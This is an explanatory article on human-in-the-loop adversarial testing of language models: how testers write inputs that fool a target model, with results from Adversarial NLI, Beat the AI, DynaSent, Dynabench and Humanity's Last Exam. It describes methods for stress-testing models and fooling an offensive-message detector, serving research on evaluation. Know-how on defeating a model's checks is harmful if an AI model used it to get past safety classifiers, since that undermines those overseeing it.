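# Human-in-the-loop adversarial testing of language models: supplied prompts, minimal edits and what the failures show

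## Why people are asked to write tests that a model will fail

Human-in-the-loop adversarial testing evaluates language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to classify text, answer questions or write. A person, called the tester, tries to write inputs that one model, the target model, gets wrong but other people get right. Testers have included linguists, engineers, subject specialists and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. An early project, *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), asked writers for questions that one question-answering system would get wrong but humans could still answer.

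The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) gives two reasons for collecting inputs that models fail on: the inputs show how good current models really are, and developers can use them to train stronger ones. The first reason assumes that ordinary evaluations don't measure models well enough.

### What an ordinary test set leaves out

To test a model, researchers usually gather examples with known answers, set some aside at random and train the model on the rest. They then report its accuracy, the share of the set-aside examples that it gets right. Statisticians call such examples independently and identically distributed (iid), meaning each is a separate draw from the same pool. The accuracy is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more text from that pool.

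*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports on a contest in which some teams built language systems and others tried to break them. It argues that training a model to reduce its average error teaches it to neglect whatever is rare. Each error usually counts the same, so a model can ignore a construction that appears in few training examples (the paper's example is negation) with almost no increase in its average error.

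The test set comes from the same pool, so the construction is just as rare there. Suppose the correct answer depends on the word *not* in two of every hundred sentences, and a model that ignores the word gets those two wrong and the other ninety-eight right. Developers can't tell from its 98% accuracy that it fails whenever *not* matters. If they read through its mistakes on similar data to learn what to fix, they will find few examples of the problem.

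A failure on 2% of inputs is a 2% problem only if the inputs always come from the same pool of text and all mistakes are equally serious. Neither condition is likely to hold once a system is in public use, and Ettinger and colleagues add that some users will try to break it for fun. They also point to young children, who make subtle distinctions that have little support in the language they have heard. Testing whether a model has a comparable grasp of negation requires many examples that contain it.

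### Three tasks

Most of the experiments on this kind of testing used one of three tasks, all with short answers that are easy to check.

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For example, *I love this movie!* is positive. Some versions add a neutral label, which *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses for sentences such as *I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later*.

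In natural language inference, a model is given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with the premise *Two dogs are running through a field*. This premise entails *There are animals outdoors*, contradicts *The pets are sitting on a couch*, and is neutral towards *Some puppies are running to catch a stick*.

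In extractive question answering, the model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs the question *What causes precipitation to fall?* with a passage on meteorology, and the correct answer is *gravity*.

### Artifacts

A model can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. To build their corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs, Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained a simple classifier to label the new sentences without the captions. With nothing to infer from, the classifier should have done little better than guessing, but it was right 67% of the time. Always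 choosing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time.

The clues came from the writers' habits. Many used *nobody*, *no* or *never* to contradict a caption. They replaced a specific word with a general one, such as *dog* with *animal*, to write something certainly true. They often added a purpose or a cause to write the neutral sentence. The instructions probably contributed too. *Animal* and *outdoors*, both among the words most typical of entailment, echo the worked example that every writer had seen. Accidental patterns like these are called artifacts, and they let a model guess the answer without the ability being tested. Holding out test examples at random doesn't prevent this, because the same habits shape both the training and test sets.

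To see how much this mattered, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an easy part, which their classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. It had evidently learned more than the artifacts, but its overall score overstated its ability. Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains *no* would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

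Shortcuts remain a concern with much stronger models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for correct answers that models reached by a shortcut. It covers 3,528 solutions to contest and research-level science problems by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Having people write against a model helps reduce artifacts, because the model will probably get an input with a giveaway word right, and the writer then has to think of something else. But Potts and colleagues warn that individual workers repeat a strategy once they find one that works, which creates new artifacts. Much therefore depends on the material writers start with.

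### The basic loop

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues used a version of the procedure that later projects have varied in many ways. One of their examples shows the five steps.

1. Choose a target answer. The tester receives a passage and a label. Here the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the label was *contradiction*.
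2. Write an input. The tester wrote *Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat*.
3. See the model's output. The screen shows how probable the model finds each label. In this case it preferred *entailment*, which is wrong.
4. Try again. Had the model answered correctly, the tester would have written another sentence for the same passage and label, with up to five tries in the first round of the project and ten in later rounds.
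5. Have other people confirm the answer. Two people judge the pair without relying on the model, and a third breaks a tie. On this sentence the first two disagreed, and the third sided with the tester.

An input that passes the fifth step is a validated failure. In the first round, the model disagreed with the tester on 29.7% of the inputs, but only 18.3% of the inputs were validated failures. This second figure is the validated model error rate.

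### Four ways to start

Nie and colleagues gave their testers a passage to write about. Other projects have given their testers more or less material, which affects what they are likely to write. For example, a tester might have the sentence *I love this movie!* and a target model that classifies sentiment.

| Starting material | What the tester has | What the tester might submit | Right answer |
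|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | A target label and no text | *I went in expecting to be bored and stayed for the second showing.* | Positive |
| Starting text | *I love this movie!*, to rework freely | *I love this movie the way I love a parking ticket.* | Negative |
| Minimal edit | *I love this movie!*, to change as little as possible so as to test one thing | *I'm mad for this movie!* | Positive |
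| Generated suggestion | A draft by a second model, to accept, change or reject | *I have never loved a movie less!* | Negative |

A tester who starts with an empty text box may well type *I love this movie!*, see the model label it correctly, and then have to invent something harder. A starting text supplies a subject and a tone, and the tester can keep or discard either. When a second model generates suggestions, it does much of the inventing and the tester mainly judges the results. The tester should reject a draft such as *I love this movie, I guess*, because people would disagree about the right label.

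The minimal edit in the table comes from Ettinger and colleagues, who expected a simple system to take *mad* as a sign of anger. If a model gets the original sentence right and the edited one wrong, that word is the most likely cause, since so little else has changed. A mistake on the parking-ticket sentence is harder to interpret, because the irony, the comparison or the word *love* may have misled the model.

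Older papers often use "prompt" for the text a tester reads before writing. Potts and colleagues, for instance, compared a "Prompt" condition, in which crowdworkers edited an existing sentence, with one in which they wrote from scratch. Today the word usually means the input to a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a test of 544 prompts. "Starting text" is a less ambiguous name for a supplied prompt in the older sense.

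### Inability, refusal and broken rules

The failures that matter in this kind of testing are those of capability, where the model attempts the task and gets it wrong. A chatbot may also refuse to answer, or a user may persuade it to produce something its developer has forbidden, but those outcomes concern the model's rules and how well they hold. A refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have answered, so a tester who counted refusals as errors would understate its abilities.

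Some projects exclude unsafe prompts from the start. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction, and *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) screened out unsafe requests before any expert graded an answer.

The subject matter of a test does not determine which kind of failure the test reveals. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied human-in-the-loop adversarial testing to a detector of offensive messages. The purpose was safety, but a detector that misses an insult has failed at its task. The offensive messages that people wrote to fool the detector contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than messages collected in the standard way, and recognising them took more understanding of language.

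### Use on much stronger models

Many of the early experiments used models from 2017 to 2022, so their error rates don't describe current models, though their comparisons between ways of testing remain useful. People still use human-in-the-loop testing because ordinary tests keep becoming too easy. Phan and colleagues built their exam after leading models had scored above 90% on a popular test of academic knowledge. They accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to review, and the finished exam has 2,500. No model in their first comparison scored above 13.4%. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) lists the best scores as of April 2026 as 56.8% and 64.7%.

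Phan and colleagues acknowledge that models' first scores on an exam of this type are low partly because of how its makers chose the questions. Sam Bowman, who had led the work on the photo-caption corpus, went further in a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*. He argued that adversarial collection is useful for finding the conditions under which models fail but cannot produce a fair fixed benchmark for comparing future models. The collected questions may not represent the task, and they disadvantage models that resemble the one used to collect them.

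Researchers have nevertheless kept building tests this way. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) had people revise questions about images until at least one leading model failed, then review them for ambiguity and wrong answers. The best of fifteen models scored 64.0%. Arnal and colleagues had business experts rewrite questions on executive decisions, about thirty times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of a checklist for a good answer. The strongest of six larger models then solved 56.9% of the questions. Experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33, but they had written the questions and checklists themselves.

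Those questions call for expertise or close attention, but elementary ones can also expose failures. Kelly and colleagues arranged simple questions in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% when each try counted separately, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

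## Setting up the loop: the model, the testers, their pay and when to stop

Before anyone writes a test, a project's organisers choose a target model, recruit testers, and decide what to pay for and when to stop. Each choice affects how many failures the testers find and what kind. Two projects with the same starting material can therefore get quite different results, so a fair comparison of starting materials has to hold these choices constant.

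### The target model

Nie and colleagues changed the target model after every round. They trained a new model on the inputs they had just collected, including those the old model got right, and asked testers to fool it. The first target was BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, replaced it. For the last two rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in the random choices made during training. The system picked a copy at random for each attempt so that testers couldn't exploit the quirks of any one copy.

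| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies with more training data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speeches, instructions |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Model disagreed with tester | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per validated failure | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

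Between the first two rounds, the validated model error rate fell by more than half, and testers took much longer to find failures. The better model probably explains most of this. But testers were also allowed ten tries instead of five, so they could stay longer on passages where the model was hard to beat. The extra unsuccessful tries also lower the error rate.

In the third round the rate rose slightly, although the model had learned from more data. The new kinds of passage seem to have caused the rise, because the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell again, to 6.9%. The overall rate alone would have made the new model look worse than the old one.

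The passages also influenced what testers wrote. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and nearly three quarters of the passages in the first two rounds contained numerals, as did 30% of the testers' sentences in the first round and 27% in the second. In the third round, only 42% of passages and 15% of sentences did. A count of failures involving numbers would therefore partly reflect the choice of passages.

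The test set for each round contains only validated failures, with the three labels in equal shares, so guessing scores 33%. After training on all three rounds and several older datasets, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first test set, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third. Nie and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the testers' sentences, without the passages, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. The passage hardly helped the model in the later rounds, and clues in the sentences alone were enough to beat guessing, so writing against a model had not eliminated such artifacts.

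The best overall score in the paper was 55.1%, by XLNet. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) adds that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, barely beat chance when it saw only a few examples of the task. All these models date from 2018 to 2020, and their scores don't show how a 2026 model would do.

Because Nie and colleagues changed several things between rounds, their results don't isolate the effect of the target model. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) came closer by using the same procedure against three models, BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF design. All three had been trained to answer questions on SQuAD. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and marked the answer in the text. A program then compared the model's answer with theirs using F1, which measures word overlap. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, so that a tester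 couldn't win just because the model answered *New York City* instead of *New York*. Each run produced 12,000 questions that the model had got wrong.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Share of questions that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Questions that another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
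| Other people's F1 on the questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The stronger models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were also harder for people. A falling human score is a warning sign, since the questions may have become harder or more of them may be faulty. Bartolo and colleagues note that these causes are difficult to tell apart.

The kinds of questions testers wrote also changed with the model. The researchers classified a hundred questions from each set. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of ordinary SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Against the stronger models, testers wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or combined several facts. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the questions that beat BiDAF, but only 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. Testers probably used more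 comparisons against BiDAF because it was worse at them.

Some failures are specific to one trained copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, the new copy gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the questions in a set where the original had got every question wrong. The figure was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. Using several copies, as Nie and colleagues did, reduces this problem, and using models of different designs should reduce it further.

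A weak target model also makes a test go out of date sooner. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 73.2 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5. The same questions were still useful for training, though. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions written against it. Training on the BiDAF questions instead raised this to 39.9, and training on questions written against RoBERTa raised it only slightly more, to 41.0. A project can therefore use an older target model to collect training data, but it needs a current one to find out where current models fail.

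### A shared interface: Dynabench

Each of these projects had to build its own website, connect a model to it and arrange for people to check the results. Researchers at Facebook and several universities built Dynabench so that others could share that work. Testers go through the basic loop in a web browser. They can also see which words most influenced the model, and explain why the right answer is right and what might have misled the model. Organisers can recruit volunteers through the site or send paid crowdworkers to it.

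Kiela and colleagues began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. All were in English and had answers that a program could easily mark right or wrong. The validated model error rates ranged from 33.24% for inference to 43.90% for hate speech.

The inference figure differs from the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues report over their three rounds, although those rounds supplied about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples. The newly added fourth round is too small to explain the difference, so the two papers must have counted differently. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the rates of different tasks, since the models and interfaces differ, and the same caution evidently applies to two reports of one task.

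Dynabench grew over the next year. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let developers upload their models, which the site then ran and scored on accuracy, speed, memory use and robustness. Users could also try out the uploaded models. *Dynatask* (2022) added a software library for creating new tasks. Phan and colleagues, whose test is meant for much stronger models, cite Dynabench and Adversarial NLI among the earlier projects that filtered questions through several stages of review.

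### The testers

Crowdworkers are cheap and numerous, but their work varies in quality. Bartolo and colleagues accepted only people with a good record on Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained them and read their practice questions. They then reviewed a sample of each person's work, such as six of the first ten tasks or eleven of the first hundred. If fewer than 80% of the sampled tasks were acceptable, they removed the worker and discarded everything that person had written.

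Models can learn the writing habits of even careful testers, so Nie and colleagues reserved some testers for the test set and trained no model on their writing. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on the part these testers wrote, a difference the researchers call negligible. However, BERT and XLNet also scored three to five points lower on the reserved part, whereas a RoBERTa trained on none of the project's data scored about the same on both (31.1% and 31.4%). So the reserved testers' inputs were probably no harder, and the trained models had picked up a little of the other testers' style.

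Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested whether advice from linguists, who know which shortcuts models tend to take, improves what crowdworkers write. About a hundred crowdworkers, in three groups, wrote sentences for natural language inference over five weekly rounds, without a live model to write against. One group received no advice. For the other two, five researchers with graduate training in linguistics analysed each week's sentences, trained a model on them and looked for artifacts. They then banned five to seven giveaway words for each label (such as *never* in contradictions) and offered small bonuses for harder techniques, such as writing a sentence that shares no content words with the original text. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

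The advice made the sentences harder for models, which were about five points less accurate on them than on the unadvised group's sentences. It also weakened the artifacts. A model that saw only the new sentences, without the texts they were about, did worse on the advised groups' data. But training on the advised data did not improve models' performance on two outside datasets, including Adversarial NLI. The chatroom had no measurable effect.

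The linguists spent one hour a week on the group that got no advice and 10 to 12 hours on the group that got advice but no chatroom. The chatroom took another 8 to 10 hours a week. With the linguists paid $40 an hour, Parrish and colleagues estimated that each example cost about $0.38 without advice, $0.50 with advice and $0.60 with both advice and the chatroom. The advice may well be worth a third more per example for a team that wants a harder test with fewer artifacts.

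Testing the strongest models on academic knowledge requires specialists. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues recruited nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

1. The contributor submitted a question, a short answer and a full explanation of the solution.
2. A program put the question to several leading models of 2024. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.
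3. A short-answer question passed if the models could not solve it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing.
4. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements.
5. The organisers and a second set of reviewers chose the final questions.

About 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models, and about 19% of those reached the public exam, so there was one published question for every 28 attempts. The organisers also kept some questions private to detect models that had just learned the public ones. In April 2025 Phan and colleagues removed questions readers had shown to be wrong. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a web search but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

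The models used as the filter still scored above zero on the finished exam, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues explain that a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a question can pass the filter because the models happened to miss it that time. Bartolo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained their models. Because of this variation, Phan and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

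The filter also lets through questions that are hard only because the fact is obscure. One published example is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. A wrong answer shows that the model lacks that fact, but is little evidence about its ability to reason. Some expert-written questions also have wrong official answers, which are harder to notice.

The exam did not stay difficult for long. Its organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and by April the best models had passed 50%. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable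 with those on the full exam, but they leave little doubt that the best models of late 2026 can answer most of the questions that were chosen because 2024 models got them wrong.

### What to pay for

Organisers can pay testers for their effort and add a bonus for each failure they find, or pay only for failures. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only when other people had confirmed the failure. Bartolo and colleagues accepted only failures, and paid $2 for a task in which the worker had to write up to five questions that beat the model. Neither team tried the other's rule, so their results show what can go wrong with each but not which one produces more or better failures.

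If organisers pay a fixed amount per task and accept only inputs that make the model fail, testers earn less per hour against a stronger model because each task takes longer. Based on average times, the $2 task pays about $13 an hour against BiDAF and $10 to $10.50 against BERT and RoBERTa. The best testers may leave just as the work becomes difficult. Nie and colleagues avoided this by raising testers' pay as the rounds got harder.

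A dataset of failures alone also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, unless the organisers record the attempts that failed to fool the model. The bonus rule keeps the inputs that the model got right, which are needed to calculate an error rate. Developers can also use them for training, where easy examples matter too. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on questions that RoBERTa had got wrong, its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions was 72.1, compared with 82.8 after training on the same number of ordinary questions. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the difficult questions removed nearly all of the loss.

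Both rules tempt testers to submit doubtful cases, because an input with a debatable answer is an easy way to make the model "wrong". The problem seems to get worse as models improve. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, checkers failed to confirm 38% of the cases where the model disagreed with the tester, and in the second and third rounds the figure was 51%. Some of those inputs may have been correct but difficult. Still, an organiser who paid for every apparent failure would have spent about half the bonus money in the later rounds on unusable inputs. Paying after confirmation, as Nie and colleagues did, avoids that expense, though someone still has to check the doubtful cases.

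Organisers can also pay testers for trying a suggested technique or for writing especially good questions. Parrish and colleagues offered workers $0.05 to $0.10 for trying a suggested technique, but the workers took up only 28.6% of these offers in one group and 21.2% in the other. More than half said they would have tried more for better pay, and the researchers recommend bonuses of at least 15% of the basic rate. Phan and colleagues paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Such prizes give contributors a reason to perfect one question instead of sending in many versions of the same trick. They work less well for a project that needs thousands of ordinary inputs, since most testers would earn nothing.

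### When to stop

A limit on attempts keeps testers from spending an hour on one passage and reduces the number of failures that arise by chance. Suppose a model makes a random slip on 5% of inputs that it can normally handle. A tester who makes five attempts has a 23% chance of seeing at least one slip, rising to 40% with ten attempts and 79% with thirty. The business experts in the project described earlier, who rewrote their questions about thirty times on average, could therefore have caught many random slips. Organisers can easily detect these by running the same input again, because the model will usually get it right. But a strict limit also leads testers to abandon the passages on which the model is hardest to beat, so any rare weaknesses there go unnoticed.

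The useful measure for a whole round is the time or money spent on each validated failure. The average times in Adversarial NLI work out to about 18 validated failures an hour per tester in the first round and 10 in the second. Half of the failures in the second round took 189 seconds or less, but the average was 355 seconds, so a minority of difficult cases took up much of the time. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets, and they expected costs to rise as models improved.

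Testers may take longer to find each failure because they are tired or have run out of ideas for the material in front of them, rather than because the model has few weaknesses left. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, the average time per failure fell from 355 to 284 seconds when the passages became more varied, even though the model had received more training. On Wikipedia passages it was still 337 seconds. Organisers can try new testers or new starting texts before ending a project because failures have become scarce.

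A round is solved when models do as well as people on its test set. RoBERTa had nearly solved the questions written against BiDAF, scoring an F1 of 73.2 compared with 78.5 for people. Nie and colleagues started each new round before the previous one was solved. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first test set, while the people who checked that round had agreed with the tester's label 86.1% of the time. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the test set excludes inputs that the checkers rejected.

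The rule is harder to apply to *Humanity's Last Exam* because nobody is an expert in all of its subjects. The exam's practical limit is what the organisers call the noise ceiling, the score at which errors in the exam hide further progress. In September 2026 Phan and colleagues released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition of the exam, in which they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Researchers can switch to HLE-Rolling when models reach the ceiling on the original.

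Old rounds remain useful after models have solved them. Testers tend to concentrate on the current model's weak points, and a new model may lose an ability that nobody is testing any more. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing every new model on all the earlier rounds as well as the latest.

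## Starting from an existing sentence or an empty box

Testers might find more failures, or different ones, if they begin with an existing text instead of an empty box. Potts and colleagues compared the two on a small scale in 2020 while building DynaSent, their dataset for sentiment classification. They chose to start from existing texts because the resulting sentences were more natural and varied. They did not report which approach fooled the model more often.

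### Round 1: sentences from real reviews

DynaSent has two rounds, and testers wrote only the second. For the first, Potts and colleagues trained RoBERTa on public collections of film, product and business reviews, then ran it on sentences from Yelp reviews to find ones it would probably get wrong. Half of the sentences they selected were ones the model had labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews.

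Such a mismatch only hints at an error, since a negative review can contain a positive sentence. Five crowdworkers therefore labelled every sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and any label that at least three of them chose was treated as correct. The model labelled *I was very mistaken, it was much more!* as negative, but four of the five crowdworkers labelled it as positive. For 47% of the sentences, most crowdworkers chose positive, negative or neutral and the model had chosen a different label.

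The researchers then trained a new model on these sentences and the older collections. They measured it with F1, which combines the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of sentences belonging to that label that the model finds. They averaged F1 over the three labels, so guessing scores about 33. The first model scored 33.3 on the round 1 test set because the researchers had picked the test sentences to produce that result. The new model scored 81.4.

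### Round 2: writing against the new model

In round 2, crowdworkers on Dynabench had up to ten attempts per task to fool the new model. Each task paid $0.30, plus another $0.30 if other people confirmed the failure. Testers had no sentence to work from in the empty-box condition, but in the starting-text condition they saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could modify it. The instructions showed how *The team did a great job* could become *The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted*, which a model that relied on the words *great job* would label positive.

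Testers fooled the new model about 19% of the time, and Potts and colleagues suggest three reasons why this was so much lower than 47%:

- The new model was harder to fool. Many testers used up all their attempts, and their unsuccessful sentences stayed in the dataset.
- Some testers misunderstood the task and submitted sentences that the model got right. *The menu was appealing*, for example, is in the dataset with the label positive from the model and the checkers alike.
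- Many testers wrote sentences with mixed feelings, such as *The place was somewhat good and not well*. The model had no label for these, so it could not be right, but they did not count as failures when the checkers chose "mixed".

The dataset's counts support the third reason. Checkers labelled about 17% of the round 2 sentences as mixed, compared with about 4% in round 1.

The two rates can't show whether collecting existing sentences works better than asking people to write new ones. The target models were different, and the researchers had chosen half of the round 1 sentences because the first model seemed to get them wrong. Randomly chosen Yelp sentences would almost certainly have fooled that model less often.

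### What changed when testers had a starting text

Potts and colleagues compared the two conditions in small pilots. They first checked whether testers used the starting texts by measuring the Levenshtein distance between each starting text and the finished sentence. This distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided it by the length of the longer text, so that 0 means an exact copy and 1 means the largest possible difference.

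The distances from the starting text formed two peaks, one for light edits and one for sentences that differed greatly from it. Almost nobody copied the text unchanged or ignored it completely.

The measure counts a long addition as a large change. In the example from the instructions, replacing *team* with *host* takes 4 character edits and adding *of making me feel unwanted* takes 27, including spaces. The new sentence has 52 characters, so the distance is 31/52, or about 0.60, even though the tester kept five of the six original words. Some apparent rewrites may therefore be starting texts with a clause added.

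Sentences from the starting-text condition were also longer than those from the empty box, closer in length to real Yelp sentences, and drew on a much larger vocabulary. To compare vocabulary, the researchers drew 100 sentences from each condition, took five words from each sentence and counted the distinct words, repeating this 500 times. Taking five words from every sentence keeps longer sentences from inflating the count.

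The researchers also read the sentences, and found that testers with an empty box had repeated themselves. Many had fooled the model by reporting other people's opinion and then contradicting it, as in *They said it would be great, but they were wrong*. Dozens of sentences used this trick, and individual testers had their own favourite tricks. Repetition makes a count of failures misleading, because fifty sentences built on one trick may reveal only one weakness. It also creates artifacts, since a model trained on those sentences could learn that *they said* followed by *but* usually signals a negative opinion. Potts and colleagues therefore put the empty-box sentences only in the training data, and marked them so that other researchers could remove them.

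These results are good evidence that starting texts make test sentences look more like real ones. The evidence that they also make the failures more varied is weaker, because much of the extra vocabulary came from the Yelp reviewers. One round 2 sentence was *This concept is really cool in name only*, which the model labelled positive and three of five checkers labelled negative. A tester could add *in name only* to praise for a restaurant, a plumber and a dentist, which would enlarge the vocabulary but repeat the same trick. Showing that the failures were more varied would require classifying the tricks in both conditions, and Potts and colleagues report no such classification.

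Neither the paper nor its appendices give a separate fooling rate for each condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether starting texts help testers find more failures. Starting texts could help by supplying awkward phrases that a tester would not have thought of, or hinder by keeping testers close to ordinary sentences, which the model handles well.

### Filling the box in advance

A larger experiment from the same year gives firmer evidence about artifacts, although its annotators were not trying to fool a model. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of collecting examples for natural language inference. Nineteen professional annotators took part, about ten for each method, and each method produced 8,500 training examples. In the basic method, an annotator read a sentence from Wikipedia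 and filled three empty boxes, one for each label.

Two of the alternatives put text in the boxes for the writer to edit or delete. One used a copy of the Wikipedia sentence, and the other used a different sentence on a similar subject, which a program had found. The researchers hoped that editing would be quicker than typing. They also hoped that the three sentences would stay similar to one another, as in minimal pairs, and so contain fewer artifacts.

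To look for artifacts, they trained RoBERTa on the new sentences without the Wikipedia text. To measure how well each dataset prepared a model for other tasks, they trained RoBERTa on the dataset and then on each of eight other language tasks, and averaged the scores. Without training on a dataset first, RoBERTa averaged 67.3.

| What the writer had | Accuracy with both texts | Accuracy with the new sentence only | Average on eight other tasks |
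|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence to read, empty boxes | 84.8% | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| A paragraph to read, empty boxes | 78.3% | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| A sentence to read, and a copy of it in each box | 82.9% | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| A sentence to read, and a similar one in each box | 82.5% | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Two similar sentences to tell apart, empty boxes (two labels only) | 91.6% | 56.9% | 69.2 |

Putting a copy of the sentence in the boxes reduced the artifacts most. Accuracy from the new sentence alone fell from 57.9% to 40.4%, not far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy with both texts fell by only two points, so careless labels can't fully explain the drop. The words that gave away the label also changed. When writers started with empty boxes, 231 of the 255 sentences containing *never* were contradictions. When they edited a copy, none of the four strongest clues was a negative word.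 The strongest was *years*, and only 135 of the 239 sentences containing it had the label associated with it.

One published example suggests why. The writer started from a Wikipedia sentence about a standpoint that was thought to promote Deaf people's right to collective space, and contradicted it by changing *promote* to *demote* and dropping the end of the sentence. Someone starting from an empty box might well have used *never*. A writer who edits a full sentence can often reverse its meaning by changing a content word, and the best word to change differs between sentences.

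Starting from an existing sentence saved annotators no time. With all five methods, they took three to four minutes for each Wikipedia sentence or paragraph, which in most cases meant writing three new sentences. Typing was probably a small part of the work compared with reading the text and thinking of sentences that fitted each label.

The experiment also helps explain the longer sentences in DynaSent. Writers who edited a copy produced sentences of 15 to 17 words on average, compared with 10 or 11 for those who started with an empty box. Both groups used about the same number of words that were not in the Wikipedia sentence, between two and five, so the extra length came from text that the first group had left in place.

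The datasets from pre-filled boxes were slightly worse for training. RoBERTa averaged 72.2 on the other tasks after training on the empty-box data, and about 70 after training on either of the edited sets. With XLNet, the gap was under one point. Bowman and colleagues conclude that open-ended writing encourages creativity that is useful in training, and that its artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They add that the other methods may still suit evaluation data. People who collect failures to measure a model therefore have more reason to use pre-filled boxes than people who want training data.

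Researchers have also tried removing the writer. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used programs to pair existing sentences, either by searching for similar ones or by translating matching sentences from other languages, so people only had to choose a label. The same budget bought about twice as many examples as writing did, but they were generally less useful. Training RoBERTa on a written dataset before other tasks changed its average score by half a point or less, while training it on an automatically paired dataset lowered the score by 3.7 to 5.3 points.

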